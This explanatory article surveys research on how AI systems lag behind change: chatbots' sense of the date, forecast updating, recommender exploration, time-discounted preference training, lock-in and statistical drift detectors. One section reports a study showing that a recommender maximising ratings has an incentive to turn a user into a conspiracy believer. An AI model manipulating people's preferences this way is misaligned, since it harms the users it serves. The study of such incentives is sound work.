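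Suzgun and colleagues also changed details in some questions to make their premises false, as a user might do by misremembering a story. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70% on these. The most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. This is the reverse of the Maduro error, in which chatbots rejected a true premise. Making chatbots more willing to accept premises would reduce errors like the Maduro one but increase errors on questions with false premises. The chatbot that spotted the most false premises (80%) came second in overall accuracy on these questions. The most accurate chatbot spotted 59% but was better at finding the right facts.

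### Which year it is

A system is more likely to search at the right time if it correctly estimates how much time has passed since its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured that estimate in two ways. It asked the model for the current year, and it gave the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" to see which verb it predicted next. A model trained on data from the 2020s will continue with "was" for 1960 and "will" for 2050. The model's implied current year was the first year for which present and future forms were more likely than past ones.

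In 13 models that had completed only the first stage of training, the implied year was within 10 months of the training cutoff on average. An older method, which uses the date of the text that a model predicts best, always gave a date that was too early, by 2.7 years on average.

A language model's answer to a direct question about the current year comes from a later stage of training, in which developers train it to follow instructions. Before that stage, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave very different years depending on how the question was worded. Afterwards it consistently answered 2023, the year its training data ended. Without other information, such a model treats its training cutoff as the present.

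Developers usually put the current date in the prompt to correct a model's outdated sense of the date. One test of this method used every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained on such prompts gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases when asked directly, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. Newer models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year, but its verb tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases. Every other model's verb tenses matched in less than 40%.

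Other methods did no better at changing both the model's answer to the direct question and its verbs. Retraining the model on text with every year shifted by a fixed amount changed the answer as intended, but the verbs exactly matched only one of eight target years. Editing the weights could change either measure but not both at once.

The 1.7% figure overstates how much these results matter for a chatbot that is a year or two out of date. Most of the 351 years were decades or centuries from the cutoff, and chatbots don't need to behave as if they were in those years. The study also didn't test whether a wrong implied year leads to worse answers or fewer searches. It does show that a model can give the right date and still write as if it were its cutoff year, so asking a chatbot for the year is a poor test of whether it will allow for the time that has passed.

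### Forecasts that moved too little

A model may find a report and still give it too little weight. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test of this called EvolveCast. They used yes-or-no questions with at least 100 individual forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. A new comment on a question often means that something has happened, so they searched for news from the week before each comment and kept the article that best matched the comment. This gave 1,613 pairs of question and news item.

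Each model forecast the question twice, once as of the question's date and once as of the article's date, with the article's title and headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They did not compare it with the final outcome, because mildly encouraging news should make a good forecaster slightly more confident regardless of the outcome.

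The experiment used six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and the other three were similar models without it.

| Model | Same direction as the crowd | Same direction when asked only for the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 35% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B (reasoning) | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | |
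| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B (reasoning) | 25% | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | |

There were three possible directions (up, down and no real change), so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Only two of the six models did as well as chance by this measure, although Yuan and colleagues write that models often get the direction right. The two larger reasoning models did better when the researchers asked only for the direction, not a probability. Part of that gain may come from their strong tendency to answer "no change", which would usually be right if most news items had little effect on the crowd's forecast.

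The study mainly found that the models' forecasts moved far too little. A model's change typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 points on a 100-point scale, after the researchers converted the crowd's probabilities to a measure of confidence. All six models were further from the crowd after the news than before it. The two larger reasoning models were less accurate about direction (32% and 30%) when given all the earlier news on a question as well as the latest item. Putting the crowd's forecast in the prompt did not measurably help.

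Some of this gap may come from the design of the test. The crowd could read whole articles and many sources, while each model had one headline, so it was sometimes reasonable for the models to change their forecasts less. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a rise from 62% to 65%. A second measure, based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, could show small changes and gave similar results, although it reflects confidence in the wording as much as in the forecast. The biggest limitation is that the models are far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

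### How much the old evidence counts

How far a forecast should move depends on how much evidence it already rests on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses, where the right answer is known exactly. If a coin with an unknown bias has landed heads k times in n tosses, and every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is

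$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%, but the next few tosses should change the first estimate much more than the second. Li and colleagues call the number of new observations that an estimate is worth its *weight*. To measure it, they gave a model some evidence with a share π of heads, added m new tosses with a share κ of heads, and fitted the model's new estimate to

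$$p_{\text{new}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here c is a constant, a is the remaining influence of the old evidence, S is the influence of the new evidence, and w is the weight. For an ideal reasoner, w equals n, the number of old tosses.

In one test, nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters received the old evidence either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts. Both forms contain the same information, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either. Across the models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

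Suppose a coin lands heads in 32 of 64 tosses, and then in 12 of the next 16. The estimated chance of heads should rise from 50% to 55%. A model that gives the first 64 tosses the weight of only 9 would raise its estimate to about 65%, while one that gives them the weight of 151 would raise it to only about 52%. The first model reacts too strongly to the recent tosses, and the second would be slow to follow a real change in the coin.

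Simply stating a probability of heads in the prompt produced a different kind of error. The statement's weight depended on how the researchers asked for the estimate. No amount of new evidence changed the answer to one question, but for another question that should have had the same answer, the statement counted as much as 54 observations. A developer who writes an assumption into a chatbot's instructions may therefore find it hard to predict how much contrary evidence will override it.

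One remedy that worked well was having the models reason in writing and record the counts before answering. With this change, 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in both forms. The answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong, so the remedy helps only if the model counts correctly. Yuan and colleagues mention a forecasting system by Kevin Murphy that applies a similar idea to news. It keeps a structured description of its current beliefs and revises it as evidence arrives, instead of adding every article to the prompt.

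News articles are harder to count as evidence than coin tosses, because ten articles may all repeat one agency report. The coin experiments do not show how a chatbot would weigh those articles, but they give a reason to expect the form of the evidence to matter as well as the amount.

### Forecasting contests in 2026

The best forecasting systems now do far better than EvolveCast's small models suggest. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026) calls a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been about 20 points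 in spring 2025.

These results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' findings because the two tests measure different things. Contests score forecasts against what happened, so a system can do well by reading all the current reports and making a new forecast each time, even if it isn't good at revising old ones. Contest entrants can also use much larger models than those in EvolveCast. The contest results show that slow updating is not a fixed limit of language models, since a system that consistently gave too little weight to news would struggle to match professionals on questions about current events.

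Forecasting contests don't test whether a system can notice an event that no one thought to ask about, because someone has already decided which events to ask about and written questions with clear rules for the answers. A good contest score is therefore weak evidence that a system would notice an unprecedented event by itself.

### Where the delay moves

For widely reported events, search cuts the delay from months to hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came out six months after 19 May 2026, but its training data contain little or nothing about an event from that day. With search, it can use a report published on the morning of the query, without labels, an alarm or retraining. Suzgun and colleagues found that by early 2026 search usually worked for facts in the day's BBC reports.

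When a language model can search for recent information, the main remaining risk is that it misses an update entirely, rather than getting it after a fixed delay. The system has to decide to search, find the right page and give it enough weight. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed about 86% of the time. The other 14% of answers can be as out of date as the training data, and readers may not be able to tell. More frequent retraining would make these failures less serious by keeping the stored knowledge newer, and more frequent searching would make them rarer.

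Systems are also limited by the reports available to them. Early reports are often incomplete, and a system that repeats them quickly will also repeat their mistakes. Events that only local media cover are harder to find, as the results for Hindi suggest. Some changes are not reported in time, like the flood that caught a Waymo car in Atlanta. Others, such as a rise in defaults among borrowers with a given record, appear in the news only after someone has measured them.

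## How systems respond when people's preferences change

A change in what one person wants rarely appears in the news. A recommender system, which picks the articles, videos or products that each user sees, has to infer it from what that user clicks on, watches or buys. Developers of language models infer what people want from ratings of the models' answers. In both cases, people can choose only among the options they are shown, so if a system never offers what someone has begun to want, it gets no evidence of the change. Unlike a lender, which finds out late whether a borrower repaid, the system may never get the correct answer.

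### A recommender with and without exploration

Suppose the reader who bought a house and started planning a holiday uses a news app that shows her 20 articles a day, all on whichever topic has her highest click rate so far. Before the purchase, she had clicked on 50 of 100 articles about houses to live in and 2 of 100 about holiday homes. Now she clicks on 5% of articles about houses to live in and would click on 50% of those about holiday homes.

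The app keeps showing her articles about dwelling houses. Its estimate for that topic falls from 50% towards 5%, but its estimate for holiday homes stays at 2% because it never shows her articles about them. Since 5% is still more than 2%, the app never switches. Her clicks drop from ten a day to one. The firm could see from this that something was wrong, but its data would not show what she would rather read.

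Now suppose that the app uses one article a day to explore, and that this article is always about holiday homes despite their poor record. After k days, the expected estimates are (2 + 0.5k)/(100 + k) for holiday homes and (50 + 0.95k)/(100 + 19k) for dwelling houses. The estimate for holiday homes becomes the higher one after 28 days, and the app switches. Before the purchase, this exploration reduced clicks by about half a click a day, or 5% of the total. Giving recent clicks more weight would shorten the wait but make the estimates noisier. Exploring a wider choice of topics would lengthen the wait. If the app drew its exploratory article at random from 20 topics, holiday homes would come up about once in 20 days, and the switch would take about 200 days.

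These numbers are invented, but an experiment with real users suggests that exploration does more good than harm. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), researchers hid part of a platform's catalogue from some users for four weeks to imitate a platform that had explored less. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the cut, and the loss grew over time, so a test lasting a few days would have understated it. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a video recommender for which exploration did much less harm when the developers spread it over 6% of user traffic instead of 2%. Both systems explored videos that few people had seen, which is a slightly different task from finding one person's new interest.

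Developers usually test a recommender by training it on part of a record of past clicks and predicting the rest. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) object that this gives only a snapshot, and propose measuring how well a retrained recommender keeps old patterns and how quickly it adapts to new ones. Their test still relies on clicks on what the earlier system offered, so it can't reveal preferences that no one had a chance to express.

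### How quickly TikTok and YouTube follow a change

Outside researchers can't give real users new interests on demand, so most measurements come from automated test accounts. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran new accounts that rewatched and liked every video on their assigned topic and followed its creator. TikTok's feed began to show clearly more of the topic after about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole test, gaming made up 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts. Feeds that favoured the assigned interest more strongly showed fewer new hashtags, which gave a new interest fewer chances to appear.

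Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested what happens when an interest ends. They first used accounts to search for videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting and watch 25 of them. Over the next 200 videos in the feed, the chosen topic made up 38 to 45%, compared with 1.5 to 8.5% for accounts where they skipped everything. They then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point.

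In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them got 30.5% cooking videos among the next 200 videos. Accounts that skipped them got 16%, and accounts that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%, about the same as an account with no history. The button works well, but users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find it.

Finally, some of the accounts that had rejected a topic started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted it as a relapse if such an account then received significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept rejecting it.

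| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When a feed returns to a topic the user had asked it to stop showing, it may be responding quickly to a renewed interest. That suits someone who has rediscovered cooking, but someone trying to give up gambling may want the earlier instruction to hold.

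YouTube's sidebar adapts to a change in viewing habits faster than its homepage does. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had bots replay the histories of real American users who watched a lot of far-right news, then switched the bots to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the earlier history contained 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. A possible explanation is that the homepage averages over a longer record, but YouTube's formula is not public.

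For someone who watches 30 videos a day, these delays range from about a day to a week. They are short because watch time gives the platform immediate feedback. But the accounts sent much clearer signals than most people do, and the delay is counted only from when the user has something to react to. A search box helps because it lets people ask for things the feed hasn't offered. The figures may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits more than three and a half years later. The researchers had trouble reproducing the methods and found that the platform's behaviour had changed.

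### When ratings from different dates conflict

Language models learn preferences more slowly, because developers collect ratings in batches. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer answer a to answer a′ with probability

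$$p(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where x is the prompt. The developers then adjust the language model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), adjusts the language model from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

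Neither method uses the date of a comparison. Suppose 80 raters preferred a blunt answer to a cautious one, opinion then changed, and the next 20 preferred the cautious one. The best fit to all 100 ratings gives the blunt answer an 80% chance of being preferred. Training treats the 20 recent ratings as noise, although they are the only ones that reflect current opinion.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed *non-stationary direct preference optimisation*, which gives older comparisons less weight. It scores each answer by how much more likely the model in training makes it than the original model did:

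$$s(x,a)=\tau\,\big[\ln\pi(a\mid x)-\ln\pi_0(a\mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The method then minimises

$$-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\sigma\big(s(x_i,a_i)-s(x_i,a'_i)\big)$$

In comparison i, raters preferred aᵢ to aᵢ′ at time tᵢ; T is the present time. Without the power of γ, the formula is ordinary DPO, which penalises the model for failing to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the method approaches ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1.

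With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 time steps. If the 100 ratings in the example arrived one per step, the 20 recent ones would have a total weight of 12.8 and the 80 older ones 7.1. The cautious answer's estimated chance of winning would rise from 20% to about 65%.

Son and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one for current preferences. If the total change in preferences stays within a fixed limit, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) when preferences stay the same. Sixteen times as much data would therefore halve the bound when preferences change, but cut it to a quarter when they don't. The proof covers only a simple class of models, and the best γ depends on how much preferences have changed, which developers would have to guess.

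The main tests used Llama 2, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters, and comparisons spread over 100 time steps. They measured how often the trained model favoured the answer that matched current preferences.

| Simulated change | Result compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Sudden, late in the record, reversing most comparisons | Up to 20 percentage points more accurate |
| Gradual, from valuing helpfulness to valuing safety | Over 10 points more accurate |
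| Gradual, from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60%, against about 55% |
| None | About the same |

Adding the date to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend by itself, hardly helped in the survey test.

These are good results for a one-line change to the formula, but the researchers simulated the drift, by switching between two automatic judges or blending two countries' answers, rather than testing people who had changed their minds. In the test on helpfulness and safety, they also set γ using the date of the simulated change, which a developer would not know. The fixed value of 0.95 in the other two tests is closer to real use. The method also cannot adapt until it receives new ratings, and raters can compare only the answers they are shown.

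Later researchers have taken up the idea. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) lists it as the improvement to DPO that deals with drift over time. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses time-dependent weights in a similar formula, but applies them to the turns of a single conversation rather than to calendar dates.

### Why following faster is not always better

A system that adapts faster to people's new answers also adapts faster to their mistakes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and did so more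 often when the choice was hard. Some of this inconsistency must be noise, since some of the repeats were within the same session.

The researchers also trained a small network on each person's answers. For people whose answers and apparent reasons both varied, its error rate was about 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest people. In three of four tests on the less steady group, the error also grew with the number of questions since training.

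Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the first kind of change and perhaps ignore the second, but that choices alone don't reveal which has happened. They suggest discounting old answers when someone has really changed their mind, and using methods that tolerate noisy ratings when the variation is random. Discounting increases the effect of noise because it reduces the amount of useful data. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, 100 steps of data are about as informative as 39 equally weighted ones, so random error grows by about 60%. Son and colleagues saw no such loss in their test without drift, possibly because they had 10,000 comparisons.

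Even when a person has really changed their mind, their newest preference may not be the one to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The system that adapts fastest will place the order. More data about Alice would help predict what she will say next week, but would not settle which of her two requests the system should follow.

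### Preferences that the system itself changes

The harder cases in Carroll and colleagues' paper are those in which the system causes the change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100, so the total after three steps is +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, over three steps or more, will therefore convert him, even though at the start he never wanted to see such material.

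Making the system look only one step ahead removes this incentive but can create an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and found a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Changing the person can pay, as with Bob |
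| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person has at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

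Regular retraining may not help. If developers collect new ratings from Bob after his conversion, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the updated model will look accurate.

These constructed examples show that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is in practice. The YouTube experiments provide some evidence against the worst fears. Automated accounts that followed only the recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users whose histories they had copied, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. But the experiments measured only what the accounts watched, so they could not test whether recommendations change people's opinions.

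### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to whole populations. Language models learn beliefs and values from people, repeat them back, and then learn from people again. The hypothesis is that this loop reduces the variety of views and can entrench false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user combines private measurements with the language model's estimate, to which they give a weight λ₂. The language model learns from each user's estimate with a weight λ₁. Users treat its view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier views. Each trip round the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If

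$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

the recycled confidence outgrows the new evidence, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong value. Otherwise it reaches the right one. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the language model gave all its users together a fixed total weight, the number of users would drop out of the condition.

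The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model discussed political and social questions with an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended close together near one extreme. This result depends partly on the set-up, since the researchers assigned the agents a level of trust in the authority and gave them no new outside evidence.

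The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version, though other measures gave conflicting results for the third. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two.

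This evidence supports the hypothesis only weakly. Qiu and colleagues call it preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A loss of variety is also a much smaller change than lock-in, because people may ask about fewer topics without becoming harder to persuade. Lock-in would be difficult to detect with the usual tools, because new ratings would match the model's answers and keep its measured error low.

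### Planning, markets and wants that nobody has expressed yet

Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek make a related argument about whole economies. Hayek wrote in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among all the people in it. According to *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024), Hayek and Ludwig von Mises concluded that no central planner could distribute goods in the way that best meets everyone's preferences.

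*Markets and Machines*, from the Montreal Economic Institute, argues that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people trade. This is a stronger objection than the one about scattered knowledge, which a large enough computer might overcome. Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure". An entrepreneur offers something new, and the profit or loss shows whether people want it. Records from before the offer can't contain the answer, so a planner who learns from them lags behind new wants for the same reason as the news app that doesn't explore.

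Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have fundamentally changed this debate, even if Hayek was right in his own time. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) identify two ways it could do so. AI can record local knowledge that people used to carry only in their heads, and it can process far more information than earlier planners could. Both abilities weaken the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Neither produces evidence about a product nobody has offered, but a planner could get it by running trials, as video platforms do when they show new videos to a small share of users.

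Hayek's defenders reply that such trials would not replace a market. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, argues that comprehensive planners would struggle to get people to reveal their wants truthfully, that people would game the planners' measures, and that someone would have to choose the plan's goals. He accepts that AI can improve planning inside firms and governments, as long as they operate within a wider system of competition and prices. Some optimists hope that AI could replace real competition with a simulation. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* criticises such proposals for treating unsolved problems as engineering details.

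Markets miss some wants too. In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, Kiesling, who shares Hayek's view of markets, grants that prices reflect only decisions to buy or sell and so can't capture everything about people's preferences. A want doesn't show up in sales if people can't afford to act on it or if no firm has thought of it.

A market's advantage therefore depends on many independent firms, each guessing what people will want next. A recommender falls between a market and a planned economy, because one firm plans the whole feed but its users can leave. If the reader switches to a rival app where she finds articles about holiday homes, the rival learns that she wants them, but the first firm can see only that she left.

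## Tests of methods that detect a shift

The news app could detect that its reader had left, but by then it was too late to help her. A firm that wants an earlier warning can monitor its model's inputs and outputs, and the model's errors once the correct answers arrive.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

Without waiting for loans to be repaid, a lender can compare this month's applicants with last year's and check whether its model is producing more high-risk scores, or less confident scores, than usual. But these checks do not measure whether the predictions are wrong. The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020, for example, did not show how many of the alerts were false.

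Measured errors show whether a model has lost accuracy, but they arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples of the delay. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a subscription service knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity. Engineers therefore monitor inputs and data quality, although these correlate only weakly with actual losses of accuracy.

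Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, so that an input monitor has nothing to detect. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month, of which 2% default, and a recession then doubles the risk for every kind of borrower without changing who borrows. The borrowers' records and a static model's scores look the same as before, so the model still predicts 40 defaults a month while the true number rises to 80. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs will raise alarms as often as before, so if its false-alarm rate was 5%, its chance of detecting the recession is also 5%. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) lists concept drift as "undetectable without test labels", where test labels are the correct answers for the new cases. Many real changes also alter the inputs slightly, so an input monitor may still detect them, but not reliably.

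### Comparing recent cases with older ones

A common way to monitor inputs is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one number at a time, such as a credit score:

1. Keep a reference set of, say, 1,000 applicants from a period when the model worked well.
2. Take the latest 100 applicants as the window.
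3. For every possible credit score, find the share of each set that falls below it, and record the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Compare this gap with what chance would produce if nothing had changed. For sets of these sizes, chance alone gives a gap above 0.142 about 5% of the time.
5. Raise an alarm if the gap is larger than that. Otherwise, replace the oldest applicants in the window with new ones and repeat.

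If 20% of the reference set and 35% of the window have scores below 650, the gap is at least 0.15 and the test raises an alarm. With a window of 50, the limit would be 0.197, so a gap of 0.15 would not raise an alarm. With a window of 500, the limit would be 0.074, so even a rise from 20% to 28% would raise one.

A larger window can therefore detect smaller shifts, but new cases take longer to fill it. If the share of applicants below 650 suddenly rises to 35%, the gap in the window of 100 typically passes its limit after about 95 new applicants. With a window of 500, this takes about 250, because the old applicants still in the window dilute the change.

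Another problem is that each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A monitor that tests 14 independent inputs separately has a 51% chance of at least one on any given day. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which also makes real shifts harder to detect.

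Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days on census data that had not drifted. The population stability index (PSI), a measure popular in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each. At the standard threshold of 0.2, with 50 cases in each day's batch, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins, chance alone gives one input an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200.

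The KS test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size, and detected a 20-year shift in people's ages on up to 90% of the days after the shift began. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised equally few false alarms but almost never detected the shift. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's detailed counts do not support this, because they are identical with and without the correction. The results for PSI are clearer, though they come from a single dataset.

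### Larger windows on images

Window size also has a large effect for images. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applied the KS test to the outputs of an image classifier after adding tiny disturbances to the images to mislead it. The AUC for telling disturbed windows from normal ones was 0.32 with 10 images, which is worse than guessing, 0.72 with 100 images and 1.00 with 500. When the same test used the network's internal features instead of its outputs, the AUC was only 0.71 even with 1,000 images, so a large window did not make up for a poor choice of signal.

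In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) studied the trade-off for drones, which may have to react within seconds. They trained networks to recognise types of landscape in one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. The shift to one of the new collections was harmful, reducing the smallest network's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then applied tests from two open-source monitoring tools to windows of 16, 32 and 64 images from the new collections.

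Detection rates generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift at a consistently high rate even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance had a low rate with small windows. Almansour and Tonguz timed the computation but not the wait for enough images, because that depends on the camera. For a drone that takes a picture every two seconds, the three windows would take 32, 64 and 128 seconds to fill. At 15 metres a second, the drone would fly almost two kilometres before the largest window was full.

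Detectors that judge each image separately do not have to wait for a window of images to fill. The six that Almansour and Tonguz tested took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but their AUCs were only 0.71 to 0.77. At a threshold that catches 95% of the images from the new collection, they would also flag 83 to 88% of the familiar ones. The study measured how often the window tests flagged shifted windows but not how often they flagged unshifted ones, so a high rate could partly reflect a test that raises alarms too easily.

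### Tests that can run indefinitely

A monitor may run for years, so it needs a limit on false alarms that holds however many times it checks the data. Recent methods achieve this by treating the test as a betting game. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which nobody can expect to make money as long as the data's distribution hasn't changed, so a large gain is evidence of a shift.

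Suppose 20% of applicants normally have scores below 650. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 when an applicant's score is below 650 and by 0.9 when it is not. Under normal conditions the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20 is at most one in 20. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks after every applicant indefinitely.

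If the share of applicants below 650 rises to 35%, wealth grows by about 5% per applicant and reaches 20 after about 60 applicants. Wealth would grow fastest with a larger stake, with multipliers of 1.75 and 0.8125. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses for the same change.

Without a reset like CUSUM's, a single bet usually loses wealth during a long normal period and must then win it back. After 1,000 normal applicants in this example, the monitor would usually need about 400 new applicants, instead of 60, to reach a wealth of 20. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured a similar effect in one published method, whose median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases.

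Zhou and colleagues' solution is to start a new bet at every case and add up the wealth of all of them. The total after case t is

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t)$$

where rₜ is the return on the latest case and λₜ is the share of wealth at stake. An alarm when M reaches 1,000 gives an average run length of at least 1,000 cases. This is a weaker guarantee than a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, since a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise one. In exchange, the monitor stays fast when the change comes late.

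Some betting methods rank each new case among all the cases so far, including those that arrived after the change. As these accumulate, the new kind of case looks less unusual and the evidence of a shift fades. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by ranking new cases against a fixed reference set. The method corrects for the dependence this creates between successive ranks, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level.

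A monitor that bets only on credit scores misses a change in incomes, but one that bets on everything gathers evidence slowly. Zhou and colleagues' monitor learns from past cases what seems to have changed and bets on that next. The game stays fair because each bet is fixed before the next case arrives. On three sets of text and image data, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The guarantee is exact only as the number of normal cases used for comparison grows without limit, but 30 were enough to control false alarms in their experiments.

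### A few true labels and many predicted ones

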